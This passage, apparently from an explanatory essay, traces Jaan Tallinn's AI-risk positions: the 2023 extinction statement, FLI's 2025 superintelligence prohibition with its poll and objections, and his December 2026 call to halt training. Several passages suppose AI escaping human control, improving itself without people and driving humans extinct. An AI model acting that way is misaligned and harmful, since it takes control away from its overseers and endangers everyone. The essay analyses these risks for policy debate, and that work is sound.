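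Tallinn himself went much further than the statement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview he gave soon after the pause letter, he put the chance of a disaster that ends all life at 1 to 50% for each generation of AI, meaning each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. He took the geometric mean of the two figures, about 7%. He thought the laboratories could manage five or six more increases, after which "we are more likely dead than not."

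The last step doesn't follow from the 7%. If each generation carries that risk independently, the chance of surviving six of them is 0.93⁶, or about 65%. It would take ten generations, or a risk of about 11% in each, to bring the chance of survival below half. His range easily includes 11%, so the conclusion could still be right, but a range that wide mostly shows how uncertain he was. He was at least willing to apply it to the past when asked about GPT-4, saying that, given what he knew beforehand, it would have been unreasonable to put the risk from training it below 1%.

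### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this." When asked about it, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that the risks of AI had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

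It is much harder to show that the statement changed what governments did. Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the timing is weak evidence that the statement led to it, because governments were already interested. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation in May, before CAIS published the statement.

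### Where the signers stand in 2026

Some of the most prominent signers have since estimated the risk. According to Axios, Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, a broader category than extinction. His company has continued to build more capable models.

Lazar and colleagues' point about urgency is also weaker now. They assumed that most signatories expected the danger to be distant, but Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Tallinn said on Chace's podcast in 2023 that he really wanted a pause longer than six months, perhaps an indefinite one, and by late 2026 he was saying publicly that training should stop.

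## What limits on superintelligence has he called for since 2025?

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for limits on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 statement had named a danger but had not proposed a remedy.

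Quinn's *Apple Co-Founder & AI ‘Godfathers’ Call for Superintelligence Pause* lists Tallinn and Steve Wozniak among the signatories from the technology industry.

### What the prohibition would require

The demand is that nobody lift the prohibition without both the scientific consensus and the public buy-in. The prohibition stays if scientists agree that a design is safe but most people still don't want it, or if the public is eager but scientists are split. Meeting both conditions doesn't require lifting the prohibition, so a signatory could accept that both hold and still oppose building superintelligence.

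*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is FLI's launch announcement, which the institute's website dates five months late. It quotes Stuart Russell, who signed, as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition. The second has less to do with safety, because the public could reject a perfectly controllable superintelligence for fear of losing their jobs to it.

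The signatories went further than the participants at Asilomar, who had left open whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. But they didn't specify how broad a "broad" consensus has to be or who decides that it exists. A vote among AI researchers would include many laboratory employees, and a panel of government appointees might be under pressure to reach the answer their governments want. The signatories also didn't say who would enforce the prohibition.

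Quinn noted that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that Sam Altman has admitted the word's meaning has shifted as AI passed what people once considered landmarks. Hardin described superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the statement uses "essentially all". A system that beats every human at law, mathematics and programming but can't manage a building site might well meet Hardin's definition but not the statement's.

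The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, offered a reading that partly avoids this problem. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he wrote that nobody should take an action that has a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. A regulator would then not have to prove that a planned system will be superintelligent. It would have to estimate the chance, and someone would have to decide how large a chance is "substantial".

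### Who signed

FLI clearly sought a broad range of signatories. They included Bengio, Hinton and Russell; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

The heads of the leading laboratories were much less willing to sign than in 2023. In its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute named two company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and mentioned researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It did not name Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, and it would surely have advertised their support had they signed. Signing in 2023 had done them no harm, but this time it would have meant calling for a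 ban on something that several of their companies were openly trying to build.

Sources differ on the number of signatures. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October 2025, and the statement's site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. If those figures are right, about nine in ten of the signatures came in the first ten days. But the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters, in a version from March 2026 or later, gives 134,015 for the same statement. The larger figure may include other petitions or reflect a later surge.

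### The poll

FLI published an opinion poll with the statement. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through a panel, weighted the sample to match the population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. FLI presumably paid for it, since its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity whether this was OK and added, "We did."

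Respondents read short descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" systems perform as well as skilled professionals across many tasks, while "superhuman" ones far exceed the best humans at virtually all of them. The overall positions were as follows, with a few per cent giving none of these answers.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
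| Develop it only after it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

FLI's headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two answers on superhuman AI. Hardin presented it as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of those people never want superhuman AI. Max Tegmark stretched the results further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", so his 95% includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, and about 11% who were content to let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way.

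The descriptions may have encouraged caution too. They mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but respondents also read that many researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman in perhaps months or even weeks.

Some of the U.S. public's opinions on AI seem weakly held. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least as many supported regulating AI like software, so at least 28% must have supported both, although it is hard to see how a government could do both at once. The general wish for more control is much clearer, as 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation.

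### Would the conditions hold today?

Suppose governments had adopted the prohibition in 2025, and a company applied in December 2026 to have it lifted.

Anthropic would fail the first condition, which requires a broad consensus that superintelligence will be safe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger admitted in September that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects that FLI funded in 2015, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to turn out safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Plenty of researchers disagree with them, but there is no broad consensus while specialists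 this senior say the opposite.

The condition of strong public buy-in is also unmet, though the evidence is thinner. Only 16% of Bryson Gillette's respondents were content to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions. In July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) described American adults as having mixed views about AI's implications. Mixed views fall well short of strong buy-in, but that finding concerns AI in general, and neither survey covered anyone outside the United States.

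The two conditions are linked, though, because a real scientific consensus might win over the third of Bryson Gillette's respondents who were waiting for proof of safety. Added to the 16% already in favour, they would bring support to about 50%. If everyone in the ambiguous group joined them, support would reach 66%, with 30% still opposed on principle. The signatories also left open whether that would count as "strong" buy-in.

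### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and others criticised the statement on X. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they objected that a moratorium would be difficult to implement and that the statement gives no details on how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. His argument is a good defence of the 2023 sentence, which required no particular act. It works less well for a prohibition, which a person could reasonably support or oppose depending on who enforces it and how.

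Mowshowitz defended the statement partly by comparing it with the pause letter, which he had refused to sign. He complained that people had used that letter for years to attack anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that the new statement doesn't stop anyone from building ordinary AI, and that its loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a sensible version would hardly affect development in that time. That is a fair point against those opponents, but it doesn't apply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and wants it soon.

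A deeper problem is that nobody may be able to show that a superintelligence is safe before one exists. Tests on weaker systems can mislead, because researchers can learn little about a system that can escape human control by studying one that can't. If so, the first condition can never be met, and the prohibition is permanent in practice, whatever Russell called it. The best reply is probably Bengio's call, in the launch announcement, for scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Scientists could check a design for that property before anyone built the system, but nobody has such a design. Still, if safety can't be established beforehand, that seems a better reason not to build a superintelligence than to build one to find out whether it is safe.

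Enforcement could also be dangerous. To stop superintelligence everywhere, some authority would have to monitor the world's large data centres and be able to shut them down. A government with that power could abuse it or secretly build the forbidden system for itself. Supporters can answer that superintelligence would concentrate power too. In the FLI poll, 65% called the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Which risk is greater depends on how much inspectors need to see. The risk from enforcement looks tolerable if they only have to monitor a small number of very large facilities, but it gets much worse if developers learn to do the same work on ordinary computers.

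A prohibition in one country might let another take the lead, and 59% of the poll's respondents considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Quinn described the proposal as global, which would answer this objection if other governments joined and allowed inspection. Supporters can also argue that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control the AI it has built. That should persuade a government that believes the danger is real, but that government can't rely on its rivals to believe it too.

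### Other statements

There is no clear evidence that Tallinn signed any of four related texts. The Future of Life Institute lists a February 2024 letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. It also lists the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose supporters want AI to serve people instead of replacing them. The other two are the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, and the Team Human statement, which CAIS issued in 2026.

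### The call to halt training

In December 2026 Tallinn went beyond the statement he had signed, telling the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years", though reporters differ on the condition he attached. Dina reports him saying this will happen if AI is not kept under human control. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports him saying it will happen if governments fail to regulate. The second is a much bolder forecast, because humans might keep control of AI without government help.

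Tallinn said that capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop." If human engineers alone improved a system by a fixed amount each month, its capability would rise in a straight line, but if the system also does the engineering, each improvement speeds up the next. A system that raised its own capability by 10% a month would double it in a little over seven months, and double it again in about the same time. The Asilomar participants had wanted strict controls on this process, which is called recursive self-improvement.

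On Hsu's podcast in April, he had said this could lead to AI building its own infrastructure and making its own improvements without people, who might be too slow to be useful. He feared that AI could drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to many other species.

Tallinn called for a moratorium on training AI models. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), people could keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more carefully. International Business Times described a narrower moratorium that would cover only frontier models, the most advanced ones. The narrower version would let a hospital train a small model to read X-rays, but either version would stop the main work of Anthropic and its competitors. Amodei also spoke about the issue that week but did not call for an outright moratorium.

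The 2025 statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence, which is a different policy from halting training. Companies could still train stronger models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, so regulators would have to judge how capable a system will be before it is trained. If they underestimated its capability, they would find out only after training. A moratorium on training would not require such forecasts, but it would also stop many models that would never have been dangerous.

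One intermediate option is to limit how far each new model may advance, but that requires a good way to measure the advance. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that a limit on that measure alone would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. Dina reported that Kaplan worried laboratories would then rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought might be riskier. Limits on computing power, which Tallinn favoured in 2023, have a similar weakness. An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

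A complete halt avoids these problems, but a company could still train a new model in secret, because data centres would keep running existing models and many of the same chips can be used for training. Researchers could also keep using existing models to help design better ones for when the moratorium ends.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2025 statement, Tallinn could have moved from one demand to the other without changing his mind about the danger. If the statement forbids any action with a substantial chance of causing superintelligence, it forbids more training runs as AI gets better at building AI. Someone who thinks every frontier run now carries such a chance would have to oppose them all. Tallinn did not make this argument to the BBC, but it fits the reason he gave.

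He said the Trump administration took one step in the right direction when it decided to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April, he had cited Anthropic's own delay of Mythos as an example of restraint. Both actions kept a finished model from the public, but neither would have prevented a company from training the next one.
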